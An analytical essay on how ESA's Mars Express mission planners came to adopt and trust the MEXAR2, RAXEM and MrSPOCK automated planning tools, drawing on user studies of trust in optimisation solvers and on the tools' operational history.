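The developers could not test MEXAR on mission planners while they were building it. Cortellessa and colleagues instead recruited two doctoral students and two research programmers, who knew planning and scheduling systems but had no part in the project. Three of them received training in sessions of 60 and 30 minutes. The next day, the participants spent about an hour inspecting a dumping problem, solving it and choosing the best plan. They thought aloud as they worked, while an experimenter watched in silence and recorded their voices and screens.

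The participants liked the displays. They used the timelines for an overview and then the tables to check details. But MEXAR's descriptions of its algorithms and their parameters were poor or missing, and the participants were confused and tended to pick an algorithm at random.

Having a few people think aloud can be a good enough way to find the confusing parts of an interface. The participants' difficulty in choosing an algorithm is more believable because they knew planning software, and mission planners without that background would probably not have found the choice easier. Their praise for the displays is weaker evidence because they had not worked on Mars Express and could not judge whether the timelines showed the real problem. The researchers also did not measure trust or test a version without the timelines.

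The glass box therefore showed users the problem and the plan, but not why they should prefer tabu search to random sampling. Cortellessa and colleagues wanted to explain the options through abstractions or metaphors and hide the technical detail. MEXAR2's settings, such as priorities and a minimum dump duration, were closer to the planners' own concerns.

### When people hand over a problem

Some of the developers then studied users' attitudes in controlled experiments. In *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, Cortellessa, Giuliani and colleagues (2005) let people either leave a scheduling problem entirely to the solver or work out a solution with it, to see how the choice depended on the user's expertise and the problem's difficulty.

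They found that the effect of expertise depends on how difficult the problem is, so a simple rule such as "experts want control" would be misleading. If the finding carries over to mission planning, the same display and degree of automation may not suit a planner equally well in easy and hard months.

The researchers also found that people asked for explanations more often when the solver had failed. This makes sense for dump planning, where planners can see from the curves that a plan keeps every store below its limit but need to know why when no such plan exists. In the earlier example with the halved first window, it would be useful to tell them that the short window and the two stores are the bottleneck. MEXAR could show that a store overflowed, but its developers had left explanations of overbooked windows for future work.

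The experiment was about choosing between two ways of using a solver, so it does not show why someone would refuse to use one at all. A person who asks for an explanation may still not trust the solver after reading it.

People's opinions of a solver can also depend on how it provides help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and help from an algorithm that always found the shortest solution. In one condition, participants clicked a button for help. In the other, they chose in advance how long they could be idle before the program stepped in. They performed about equally well in both conditions, but those who used the timer viewed the AI more favourably.

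### Seeing more and judging better

A display can make people trust a poor solver. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, tested this with a problem somewhat like dump planning, in which a company has to send electricians to customers within fixed time slots while keeping the total distance short. In the first of two studies, 28 people rated a good solver and a poor one, whose routes were 30% longer. They saw each solver with and without an animation of its intermediate solutions and a chart of the distance falling.

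The animation and chart raised trust in the poor solver but not significantly in the good one. The number of participants who trusted the poor solver more than the good one rose from 5 of 28 without them to 13 with them. One participant found the chart's line convincing because it was "clearly dropping down", though it fell for both solvers. The researchers had scaled the chart to make the slopes look similar, because people in a pilot test had judged the solvers by the slope. A chart with a fixed scale might have misled fewer people.

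In the second study, 30 people rated three solvers. Ten could only look at the routes, ten could change them by hand, and ten could also have the computer reorder one electrician's visits. A participant who tried to improve a route and failed had a reason to trust the solver, and one who succeeded had a reason not to:

| Solver | Extra distance | Solutions improved by hand | Solutions improved with computer help |
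|---|---|---|---|
| Good | none | none | one case among all participants |
| Medium | 15% | 2.4 of 6 on average | 3 of 6 |
| Poor | 30% | 3.6 of 6 on average | 5 of 6 |

Half of those who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one. None of those with computer help did.

MEXAR's users could not check a plan this way, because they could not move a single dump and watch the result. A planner who could merge dumps by hand might have noticed that MEXAR2's plan for Tresoldi's 21-day period was longer than necessary. However, Liu and colleagues expect their approach to work less well when a solution has to meet several goals. A plan with two fewer dumps but a slightly fuller store is not necessarily better.

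Explanations in words have given mixed results. For *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The plans came from a conventional solver that was always right and a language model that the researchers arranged to be right half the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in the solver rose from 5.7 to 6.3 once they learned that its plans were correct. Their trust in the language model stayed at about 4, and explanations of its plans made no significant difference.

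The explanations helped participants judge the plans. They assessed 1.76 of 2 plans correctly on average, compared with 1.52 without explanations. But the comparison was uneven, because participants who received an explanation learned whether the plan was correct before they had to accept or reject it. Without an explanation, they had to decide before finding out. Surprisingly, some participants made mistakes even after learning the answer.

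*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports the opposite result for trust. In that experiment, people worked on tasks in Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier trials to choose what to try next. Explanations given as rules, pictures or text all raised their scores on a trust questionnaire. The two results may differ because many of Chen and colleagues' explanations pointed out mistakes, which gave people little reason to trust the planner more. A higher trust score is good only if the solver deserves it, as the electricians' routes show.

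### Why MEXAR stayed a "nice demo"

In a paper they revised in April 2004, Cortellessa and colleagues report that MEXAR, a program for planning dumps, was available to the mission planners and that reactions had been quite positive. Dump planning was overloading the team in those months, but the planners still did not use the program.

The main reason, according to Cesta and colleagues, is that during the study they had no real data from the spacecraft, or even data from a realistic simulation of its normal operation. They never validated MEXAR on mission data, so it remained what they call a "nice demo". Planners can use a clear timeline of a test problem to check that the model includes the right kinds of stores and windows, but not to check whether the solver will cope with a real week at Mars.

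The requirements were also incomplete. When the developers returned to the problem in 2004, they had to learn about constraints that staff had introduced to deal with operational difficulties. MEXAR's main goal, minimising delay, did not last either. Nobody looking at MEXAR's screen in 2002 could have spotted a missing rule if the need for it arose only after the spacecraft reached Mars.

The developers also lacked descriptions of the files that a working tool would have to exchange with ESOC's other software. MEXAR2 later used the Visual Basic tool's formats, but ESA's staff did not have that tool until after the launch. MEXAR's users could save the solution table as a file, and Cortellessa and colleagues thought it possible to generate dump commands from its lines. A planner with commands to send up in a day or two would have had to do this extra work before the plan was of any use.

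The developers later made a similar distinction. *From Demo to Practice* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2006) separates the first study, whose prototype captured the main aspects of the problem, from a second effort that produced an application fully integrated into operations. MEXAR's displays were not enough to get it used, but they may still have mattered, because the lack of real data, complete requirements or file descriptions could each have kept even a well-trusted program out of operations.

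## How MEXAR2 won its place in daily operations

MEXAR2 grew out of a workshop on planning for space missions that ESOC hosted in June 2004. According to Rabenau and colleagues, the Italian group proposed an operational version of its prototype there. Oddi and Policella had a paper in the proceedings on using maximum flow to make dump plans more robust, so the group already had the core of a better solver. The mission planners had by then dealt with half a year of overload, and eight months after the workshop they were using MEXAR2 every day.

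### From the workshop to the handover

The developers spent the first three months working with real data. Cesta and colleagues write that senior members of the planning team introduced them to the mission's data and to the constraints that staff had added to cope with operational problems. Rabenau and colleagues recall that the team could assemble the requirements and the data "within a very short time" because of its experience with the Visual Basic tool. Nobody could have done that in 2002, before the spacecraft had flown. The developers also say the prototype sped up the work, although connecting the solver to ESOC's real data flow still took considerable effort.

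After about three months they were delivering increasingly accurate versions that could handle real files and real planning problems. A parallel test against the old procedure took another three months, and MEXAR2 became the main tool in February 2005. (Counted from late June, two periods of three months end in December, so either the developers rounded the dates or some weeks passed between the steps.)

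Rabenau and colleagues describe a less orderly process. A first version was ready quickly. After some tests and fixes, it was good enough for operational planning and already improved on the old method. Several later deliveries added functions. If some of this happened before February, the parallel test covered a program that was still changing. Neither group explains which plan went to the spacecraft when both procedures had produced one.

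ESA may have signed a contract only late in this period. The contract that Cesta and colleagues acknowledge in 2006 has "05" in its number, while the one for the prototype study, which began in November 2000, has "00". If these digits are years, as they seem to be, the planners had months to try the tool before ESA formally committed to it.

### Deliveries, faults and fixes

The planning team tested each delivery and wrote *anomaly reports*, which describe what a program did wrong. The developers fixed the faults quickly, so a planner who found, say, a dump that ran past the end of its window would not have had to work around the problem for months.

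Policella told ESA in 2008 that changes could be so quick because the technology was flexible enough to capture many specific requirements that would otherwise have needed a costly redesign of the software specification. In a program of this type, the description of the stores, windows and rules is largely separate from the search for a plan, so developers can often change a rule without rewriting the solver. Policella had helped build MEXAR2, so he was not a neutral judge, but the planners' side also reports that the fixes came fast.

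The unchanged file formats also made the trial easier, because the team could run both programs side by side without first rebuilding ESOC's planning system. Planners could probably follow MEXAR2's dumps in the kind of spreadsheet they already used to track fill levels. They also didn't need to trust MEXAR2 much to start using it, because if a new delivery failed on the morning when the commands were due, they could still make a plan with the Visual Basic tool.

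### What three months of testing could show

The two procedures would rarely have produced the same list of dumps, because many valid plans exist for the same days. The planners therefore had to compare outcomes, such as predicted losses and fill levels. The developers' 2006 papers contain no such results from the parallel test.

Even a perfect result would have left room for doubt. Suppose the test lasted 90 days and MEXAR2 produced a good plan on every one of them, which is a generous assumption given the anomaly reports. If each day carries the same independent chance $p$ of a bad plan, the probability of 90 good days in a row is

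$$(1-p)^{90}$$

This drops below 5% only when $p$ is above about 3.3%. So even a test with no bad plans would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one bad plan a month. If the developers had changed the solver two weeks before the handover, only the last 14 days would have tested the version that went into use, and the 3.3% limit would rise to 19%.

Real days are not independent or equally difficult, and a few weeks with little spare capacity test a tool better than a whole season in which all the data fits. If the test ran until shortly before the handover, it included part of the period from mid-January to mid-February, the most demanding of the four 2005 test periods. Planners who saw MEXAR2 get through those weeks had more reason to rely on it than the number of days alone suggests.

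### Testing the interface on its users

The planners seem to have started using MEXAR2 daily before its interface was finished. In 2006, Cesta and colleagues described the user interface as an addition from "more recent work", and Rabenau and colleagues mentioned it as part of the final version.

The developers checked an intermediate version with a *heuristic evaluation*, in which usability experts or developers compare an interface with a list of recognised principles. They look at fixed features, such as labels and buttons, and at how the program behaves in use. The evaluation showed that MEXAR2 gave users too little feedback about what it was doing and that some of its terms came from the software rather than from the planners' work. It also lacked a relevant input dialog and help for people entering data. The developers fixed every problem they had rated as severe.

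They then ran a think-aloud test of the final version with the real users, which they had been unable to do with the prototype. Unlike the four outsiders who had tested MEXAR, mission planners can tell whether a term on the screen matches the one they use at work. Cesta and colleagues report that the test confirmed the "general effectiveness" of the interaction and that the users were satisfied when interviewed afterwards. They don't say how many users took part, what tasks the users did or how many mistakes they made.

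The number was probably small. In 2004 Cortellessa and colleagues thanked four Mars Express mission planners by name, including Michel Denis and Erhard Rabenau, who both later wrote about these tools with the developers. In a group like that, people interviewed about the program are also talking about their colleagues.

Cesta and colleagues say that MEXAR's interface was meant to convince people to trust the solver and "the AI approach as a whole", while MEXAR2's had the more conventional job of giving access to the solver's functions. But elsewhere in the same paper they list improving the user's trust among the purposes of MEXAR2's interface, and they give winning that trust as a reason for the usability tests. The more modest role fits the dates better, because the developers completed the interface after February 2005, too late for it to be why planners adopted MEXAR2. It may still have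 made them more comfortable with the tool.

MEXAR's timelines may still have had a delayed effect. Some of the planners who saw them in 2002 were still at ESOC when the developers returned with a new proposal, and strangers might have found it harder to get the mission's data. But a team that needed several people for the dumps alone might have listened to anyone with a plausible offer.

### Six possible causes

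Before MEXAR2 existed, Cortellessa and colleagues listed what they believed would make people give up a familiar way of working: better and faster results, more stimulating work, less annoyance, certainty that the results were correct and, "above all", the chance to take part and stay in charge of the final decisions. Their own prototype is evidence against that ranking, because the planners did not use it even though it left them in charge.

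The table compares the two programs on six conditions that could explain why planners came to rely on MEXAR2:

| Condition | MEXAR, from 2002 | MEXAR2, by February 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from tedious work | promised before the work existed | offered to an overloaded team |
| Results checked against the old procedure | no | yes, for three months |
| Real mission data | no | yes |
| Familiar interfaces | familiar tables, no working file exchange | same file formats as the Visual Basic tool |
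| Responsive developers | a joint study | quick fixes after each delivery |
| Planners keep control | yes | yes |

*Control* is the only condition that both programs fully met, so it cannot explain on its own why planners used only one of them, though it may still have been necessary. Cortellessa and colleagues noticed a real interest among MEXAR's users in a tool that would do the boring work and leave the final choice to people. Nobody offered the planners a MEXAR2 that sent commands without their approval, but they might well have refused it.

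*Relief from tedious work* is a well-documented motive, and the overtime that Cesta and colleagues report is part of the evidence. But the work was just as tedious in early 2004, when MEXAR was available and the planners managed without it. Relief explains why they wanted a tool, and perhaps why they found time to test successive deliveries on top of their normal duties. But wanting relief is no reason to believe that a plan is right, and a tired planner may even check it with too little care.

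The developers mainly credit *real data* for the difference, since they blame the prototype's failure on the lack of it. With the mission's files loaded, planners could look at a plan for a week they knew and recognise the observations in it. The effect of real data is hard to separate from that of the *parallel test*, which would have been impossible without it. The test also let planners compare the tool with a procedure they already relied on.

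Such a comparison would also address the only doubt that ESA's staff are known to have expressed in any detail. Cesta and colleagues quote users of RAXEM, the later tool for sending commands to the spacecraft, who at first doubted that an AI program could do better than a team of very experienced engineers. If the planners felt the same about MEXAR2 in 2004, running it next to their own procedure would have answered that doubt more directly than any display of its model. But no published account quotes a planner saying that the test was what convinced them. ESA wrote only that the tool had "successfully passed initial testing and validation".

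Both sides write that they kept the familiar interfaces to allow a smooth transition. They assumed at the start of the project that this would help, and nobody tried a version with new formats to see whether planners would resist it. The familiar formats probably mattered less for planners' comfort than for making the parallel test and the fallback easy.

Rabenau and colleagues, writing from the users' side, support the *responsive developers* explanation by describing anomaly reports and quick fixes. Looking back in 2009, Bernardi and colleagues attributed the whole Mars Express experience to incremental development and a "trustful relationship" between the daily users and the developers. The two groups had already worked together on the prototype for twenty months, so knowing each other was not enough. In 2004 the planners could for the first time report a fault in their daily work and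 see it fixed. This gave them a reason to trust the developers even if they expected the program to fail occasionally.

The developers have explained their success differently over the years. In 2006 they stressed gradual work on intermediate versions and constant feedback from users. *Deploying Interactive Mission Planning Tools* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2011) credits careful modelling of the problem, the constraint-based algorithms and the services for users. ISTC-CNR's later project page, *Mars Express Data Planning Tool MEXAR2 Maintenance*, credits efficient planning methods and careful interaction design. None of these explanations mentions the parallel test, although it is the step that most resembles evidence. Part of the reason may be that readers of an AI journal want to hear about methods. All of these explanations are the developers' opinions about their own work, and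 none is based on a comparison with a version that lacked the credited feature.

### Too many changes at once

Comparing two programs is not enough to separate the effects of six possible causes, and these two also differed in other ways. Between 2002 and 2005, the solver's main goal changed from keeping delays short to avoiding data loss. The planners learned what they needed by running a real mission, and extra ground stations let the spacecraft produce more data than its designers had intended. Any of these changes could have made a working tool easier to build or more necessary.

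Distrust may not have been the main obstacle. Neither Cesta and colleagues nor Rabenau and colleagues mention it when they explain why the prototype, MEXAR, went unused. The planners could hardly have run the mission with MEXAR even if they had trusted it fully, but they could try MEXAR2 for months with only a little trust in it. The scepticism was real enough for the developers to mention it in several papers, but it may not have decided whether the planners adopted either tool.

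Different conditions probably mattered at different times. The overload got the developers a hearing. Real data and the old file formats then made a trial possible, and by the end of it the planners had seen enough good plans and repaired faults to stop making plans themselves. They probably assumed throughout that they would keep control. This order fits the dates, but it is a reconstruction. To confirm it, someone would have had to ask the planners in February 2005, separately from the people who had written the new procedure, why they were willing to give up the old one.

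### Use, trust and deserved trust

There is strong evidence that planners *used* MEXAR2. The developers say daily use began in February 2005, Rabenau and colleagues describe the tool as integrated in the planning process, and in 2008 ESA called it an integral part of the mission planning system. But people also use programs they have doubts about, particularly once they have stopped using the alternative.

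The evidence that they *trusted* it is more indirect. The best sign is that MEXAR2 replaced the old procedure instead of running beside it indefinitely, which suggests that planners relied on its output without redoing the work. But ESA later supplied the display program for validating MEXAR2's results, so people at ESOC still wanted to look at the plans for themselves. Planners may have trusted the program to make a plan but not to be the only judge of it. In the abstract of their 2007 article, written with several of ESA's own staff, Cesta and colleagues call MEXAR2 a "work companion", which fits this arrangement but doesn't show how much planners trusted the tool.

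Whether the operators' trust was deserved depends on how often the plans were wrong, which user satisfaction does not show. Cesta and colleagues write that ESA's initial scepticism turned into "huge satisfaction". In 2007 MEXAR2 won the best application prize at ICAPS, the main international conference on automated planning. In ESA's *Artificial intelligence for robotic exploration* (2008), the AI researcher Ari Jónsson, formerly of NASA, praised it for working "fast and well" and for solving the whole problem without simplifying it to suit the technology. Jónsson knew the field from helping to develop MAPGEN, the planning tool for NASA's Mars rovers, but he shared the developers' interest in seeing AI succeed in mission control, and he reported no test of MEXAR2. His praise for solving the whole problem is also too generous, since planners had to write rules by hand to cover the camera's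 second packet store.

Planning was also easy in the first months after the handover, because downlink capacity soon far exceeded the amount of data the instruments produced. A much weaker program could therefore have earned the planners' confidence that spring.

The anomaly reports would be better evidence than prizes or praise, especially if they recorded whether a planner had caught each fault before the commands went to the spacecraft. The 2006 papers give no numbers for these reports. Faults continued after the early deliveries, since ISTC-CNR lists removing malfunctions among its tasks in a maintenance project that ran from 2014 to 2020. That is normal for software in long use, and the institute does not say how serious the faults were.

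Experience could have corrected some mistaken beliefs about MEXAR2 but not others. If the planners had been wrong to believe that its plans prevented data loss, they would have found out, because when a store overflowed, scientists would sooner or later have noticed an incomplete observation. But a plan with far more dumps than necessary still returns all the data, so no one complains. Tresoldi found such plans only by building a rival method and running it on the same days, which the planners had neither the time nor any obvious reason to do.

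## Whether acceptance lasted and extended to other planning tasks

As far as published sources show, ESA's planners were still making dump plans with MEXAR2 nearly nineteen years after the handover. In that time the same developers built two more tools for Mars Express. RAXEM planned the sending of commands to the spacecraft and went into daily use. MrSPOCK drafted long-term plans, but there is no evidence that it was ever used routinely.

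### MEXAR2 from 2005 to 2024

The developers kept changing MEXAR2 as the mission changed. ISTC-CNR's *TOOLS*, a project page, records an update in 2008 to meet new requirements from the planners, and ISTC-CNR (2009) describes a more stable version delivered the following year. A four-year maintenance agreement with the planning team then ran to the end of 2012. According to ISTC-CNR's *TOOLS2*, ESA renewed it each year if the mission continued. In the later maintenance project, from 2014 to 2020, the developers also changed the program's model of the mission and its optimization algorithms.

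This was necessary because the mission changed. In 2003, for example, Mars Express carried a small camera only to photograph the release of its lander. Between 2016 and 2018, ESA turned the camera into a regular scientific instrument, which now produces hundreds or even thousands of images a month.

The last confirmed use of MEXAR2 dates from 2023, based on a review of the mission that Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues submitted that October and published in March 2024. They write that planners set the downlink priorities with "an Artificial Intelligence system" and cite the developers' 2007 article on MEXAR2. They don't name the tool in the text, but they don't mention a successor either. The review is better evidence of use than the developers' own pages because several of its authors work at ESOC and none of them developed MEXAR2.

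*Mars Express updates software and extends its lifetime until 2034* (2025) reports that ESOC had sent the spacecraft new software to keep it working into its third decade. Mars Express will need dump plans for as long as it stores data, but the longer mission does not show which program makes them now.

### What the memory fault changed

The memory fault of 2011 affected the commands waiting on board. The spacecraft kept them in a timeline with room for 3,000 commands and copied the next ones due into a smaller cache. Copying errors repeatedly sent the spacecraft into safe mode, and ESA suspended science operations on 16 October. The engineers switched to a backup timeline with room for only 117 commands. Mars Express needs about 1,000 a day, so the old timeline could hold three days of work and the backup less than three hours.

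The engineers solved this by storing commands in files, each containing one complete activity, such as an observation. The spacecraft unpacks a file into the short timeline a few seconds before its first command is due. They also turned about 40 common command sequences into on-board procedures that a single command can start. According to Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues, this cut the weekly load from around 7,000 commands to 2,500.

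MEXAR2 still had the same basic problem to solve after these changes, because the instruments still recorded their data in the same memory. It is unclear how much the developers had to alter the program's output. The 2024 review mentions a "downlink priority scheme", which could be a loose description of a dump plan or may mean that the commands had taken a new form.

Planners originally sent up a new dump plan every day or two, but ISTC-CNR writes that they later solved the problem weekly. Prediction errors then have longer to build up. If an instrument produces 60 Mbit a day more than forecast and the dumps remove none of the surplus, 120 Mbit accumulate in two days and 420 Mbit in a week. Spare room in the stores therefore matters more, although the control team can still command extra dumps in real time when necessary.

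Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues also report that planning has taken about half as long since the switch to command files. This saving is separate from the one claimed for MEXAR2 in 2005, so a comparison of the planners' hours in 2004 and 2014 would include both.

### RAXEM and the sending of commands

RAXEM, short for "the reverse of MEXAR", went into use in late summer 2007. The planners had more than fifty command files to send each week, most containing 100 to 600 commands. Each file had to arrive whole, or the spacecraft might turn to point somewhere and have no instructions for what to do next.

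The program decided when to send each file and which files to send together. Distance made this awkward, because the ground station normally waited for the spacecraft to confirm that it had received and stored the commands. If a signal takes time $L$ to reach Mars, and each of $n$ commands takes $u$ to send and $p$ to store, the whole exchange lasts

$$T = 2L + n(u + p)$$

Suppose the signal takes 15 minutes each way, sending a command takes two seconds and storing it takes one. A file of 300 commands then takes 45 minutes to send, store and confirm, and two such files sent separately take 90. Sending them together takes only 60, because there is only one round trip to wait for. Planners could also accept a *reduced confirmation*, which the spacecraft sends before it has stored the commands. Both files would then take 50 minutes and fit in a 55-minute window, but the operators would not learn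 whether the commands had been stored correctly.

RAXEM also tried to reserve a *backup window* for every file, in case the transmission failed or ESA gave the ground station to a more important mission. The backup had to be at a different station or, failing that, at least twelve hours from the first attempt. According to Tresoldi, who worked from ESA's requirements, a planning program should drop the backup window first if a file does not fit, and then the full confirmation.

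Plans rarely stayed fixed because scientists sent late changes and uplink windows became unavailable. A planner could add, remove or replace a file, change its priority and run RAXEM again. The display showed which commands would be on board at any chosen moment, and gaps indicated missing files. After a safe mode, when the on-board timeline was empty, planners could use RAXEM to quickly reschedule all the files.

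Cesta and colleagues, who include several of the ESA users, report that nobody had forgotten a file or sent one twice by mistake since RAXEM was introduced. Staff had previously filled in the forms by hand, copying long, similar file names, so it makes sense that a program would help. They do not say how many mistakes staff made before.

### What the planners asked for next

Planners using RAXEM still had to prepare the operators' forms separately. If they changed a transmission time at that stage, RAXEM had no record of the change, and its information about the spacecraft could be wrong the next time they planned.

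They asked for a tool that would produce the operators' forms automatically, let them override any planned time, and warn them if the new time could cause trouble. They also wanted a searchable history of every file ever sent, better charts, and a login so that each form carried the name of the engineer responsible. RAXEM2 provided all of this. When a transmission was over, the planner entered the actual time and the program updated its record of what was on board, so the planners could follow a file from import to confirmation in one program.

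RAXEM2 also logged what users did in each session and to each file. Bernardi and colleagues do not report how often planners overruled the program, although these logs could have shown it. The figure is also unknown for MEXAR2.

In one test case, a person could improve on the solver's plan. Six of the 59 files were so urgent that they had to be sent in the first window. RAXEM2 planned three with full confirmation and two with reduced confirmation, which left no room for the sixth. When the user allowed reduced confirmation for the first three, all six fitted. RAXEM2 had kept full confirmation for the earlier files at the expense of a later one, and someone had to decide that getting every file on board mattered more. In another test, one of 58 files would not fit under any setting because the on-board timeline was already too full. The planners would have had to split a file or postpone an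 operation.

The planners briefly ran RAXEM and RAXEM2 side by side. They later told the developers that RAXEM2 had handled emergency replanning after the loss of a window, and that its warnings had prevented some mistakes that would have caused failed transmissions.

*TOOLS* dates the start of RAXEM2's daily use to autumn 2008, while Bernardi and colleagues date it to March 2009. Both may be right if planners were already running RAXEM2 every day in autumn, during the side-by-side trial, but replaced the old procedure only in March. Both dates come from the developers.

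Little is recorded about what happened to RAXEM2 afterwards. Its model was built around the 3,000-command timeline that ESA stopped using in 2011. Planners now send about 100 activity files a week, following a list that specifies their order. The maintenance agreement that ended in 2012 covered both tools, but the project that began in 2014 covered only MEXAR2, and the 2024 review describes the new way of sending commands in detail without mentioning RAXEM2. ESA probably retired it or replaced most of it. If so, the likely cause was a hardware fault that changed the task, so the decision would be weak evidence of whether the planners had been satisfied with the tool.

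### MrSPOCK and the three-month plan

MrSPOCK was for the start of the planning process, when the science team and the mission planners agreed on a rough plan for the next three months. *Looking for MrSPOCK*, by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, explains that this took so many rounds of negotiation because the science team lacked an accurate model of the spacecraft and the mission planners had only partial information about the observations. The tool was supposed to give both groups a better first draft.

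The draft assigned time in each orbit to science, communication or maintenance. Science belonged near the closest approach to Mars, and maintenance, usually done once every two to five orbits, belonged near the farthest point. Communication filled the remaining time when a ground station was available. Planners also needed four hours in every 24 to send commands, which they could split into two sessions.

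The first solver produced a single plan, but the users wanted to compare plans with different aims. The developers therefore added a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a collection of plans, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats the process. It scored each plan with a weighted sum in which lower was better:

$$f = \alpha f_{sc} + \beta f_{dw} + \gamma f_{up} + \delta f_{ta}$$

The first two terms measure unused opportunities for science and for sending data to Earth. The other two measure how unevenly the command sessions are spaced and how late they come. The planners could set the weights, and their choice could change which plan won. Suppose plan A uses 32 of 36 closest approaches for science and 70% of the possible downlink, while plan B uses 24 approaches and 90% of the downlink. If the plans are equal on command sessions and all weights are 1, the first two terms add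 up to 0.41 for A and 0.43 for B, and A wins because its total is lower. Doubling the weight for downlink raises the totals to 0.71 for A and 0.53 for B, so B wins.

In tests on mission data from 2006, the algorithm improved the score of its own first set of plans by 11% to 17% in about twenty minutes. These plans covered ten days rather than three months, and the researchers did not compare them with the planners' own. They also did not measure whether the drafts reduced the number of negotiating rounds, which was the tool's purpose.

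The users received MrSPOCK in May 2008. The developers, who were still adjusting it when they described it that year, wrote that its performance met the users' expectations. But the maintenance agreement that began at the end of 2008 covers only MEXAR2 and RAXEM2, and ESA lists only MEXAR2 and RAXEM as integrated in the mission's planning system. The 2024 review describes long-term planning without mentioning MrSPOCK. The planners evidently tried it, and may have used it for a while, but they probably did not come to depend on it.

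### The three tools compared

| Tool | Task | What the program did | What people decided | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXAR2 | sending stored data to Earth | produced a complete dump plan | priorities, settings, forced dumps, which plan to use | daily from February 2005; last confirmed in March 2024 |
| RAXEM and RAXEM2 | sending commands to the spacecraft | produced a complete uplink plan; RAXEM2 also produced forms and records | file priorities, type of confirmation, overrides | daily from 2007; no clear evidence after the 2011 fault |
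| MrSPOCK | rough plan for three months | drafted alternative plans | weights, choice of draft, all later negotiation | delivered in May 2008; no evidence of routine use |

Each of the two tools that clearly entered daily use took over a repetitive job from a single team, which could check the result within days. A draft three-month plan had to suit two teams at different sites, and they would rework it before anyone carried it out, so even a good draft could make little visible difference.

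### Trust in the method, the developers or the product

In 2008 ESA presented RAXEM and its wider planning projects as following from MEXAR2's "proven success". MEXAR2 clearly helped the developers win more work, but it is less clear that it led the planners to trust later tools. RAXEM met with scepticism at first, although the mission had by then used MEXAR2 for more than two years. The planners also tested RAXEM2 alongside RAXEM, even though both came from developers they knew well. They seem to have gained confidence in each tool separately, after a trial, and their good relationship with the developers made trials easier to arrange.

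ESA's technology staff were willing to look beyond the Rome group. Donati helped to supervise Tresoldi's thesis, which included a second solver for the problem RAXEM addressed. The solver placed files one at a time, looking ahead a little and sometimes undoing a choice. *An Automatic Planning and Scheduling System for the Mars Express Uplink Scheduling Problem* (Donati, Policella and colleagues, 2011), co-written by Tresoldi and Righini, describes the algorithms of a tool developed for ESA for the same task. There is no evidence that planners used the Milan tool in operations.

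MrSPOCK came out of ESA's Advanced Planning and Scheduling Initiative, which also involved the University of Milan, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the company VEGA. In their 2011 retrospective, Cesta and colleagues cite long-term planning tools that other researchers had built for two ESA space observatories, INTEGRAL and XMM-Newton. Paying several groups to try automated planning on different missions suggests confidence in the method. But that confidence came from people whose job was to explore new technology and who did not have to send the resulting plans to a spacecraft.

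MrSPOCK was also the best test of whether the general method would work for other planning tasks. The developers had written MEXAR2 specifically for the dump problem, but they built much of MrSPOCK from reusable planning software. They added displays of its internal model to persuade users that the approach would work for other missions, while conceding that the displays were irrelevant to the task itself. Despite this effort and a method related to MEXAR2's, there is no evidence that MrSPOCK was used routinely.

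MEXAR2's long use is stronger evidence, although habit and cost could explain part of it. The planners had given up the old procedure in 2005, so they would have needed a replacement before dropping the tool, and ESA tied renewal of the maintenance agreement to the mission's survival rather than to the quality of the plans. However, ESA had to change its planning and control software in many places anyway after the memory fault. That would have been a natural time to replace MEXAR2, but ESA kept paying for its maintenance.
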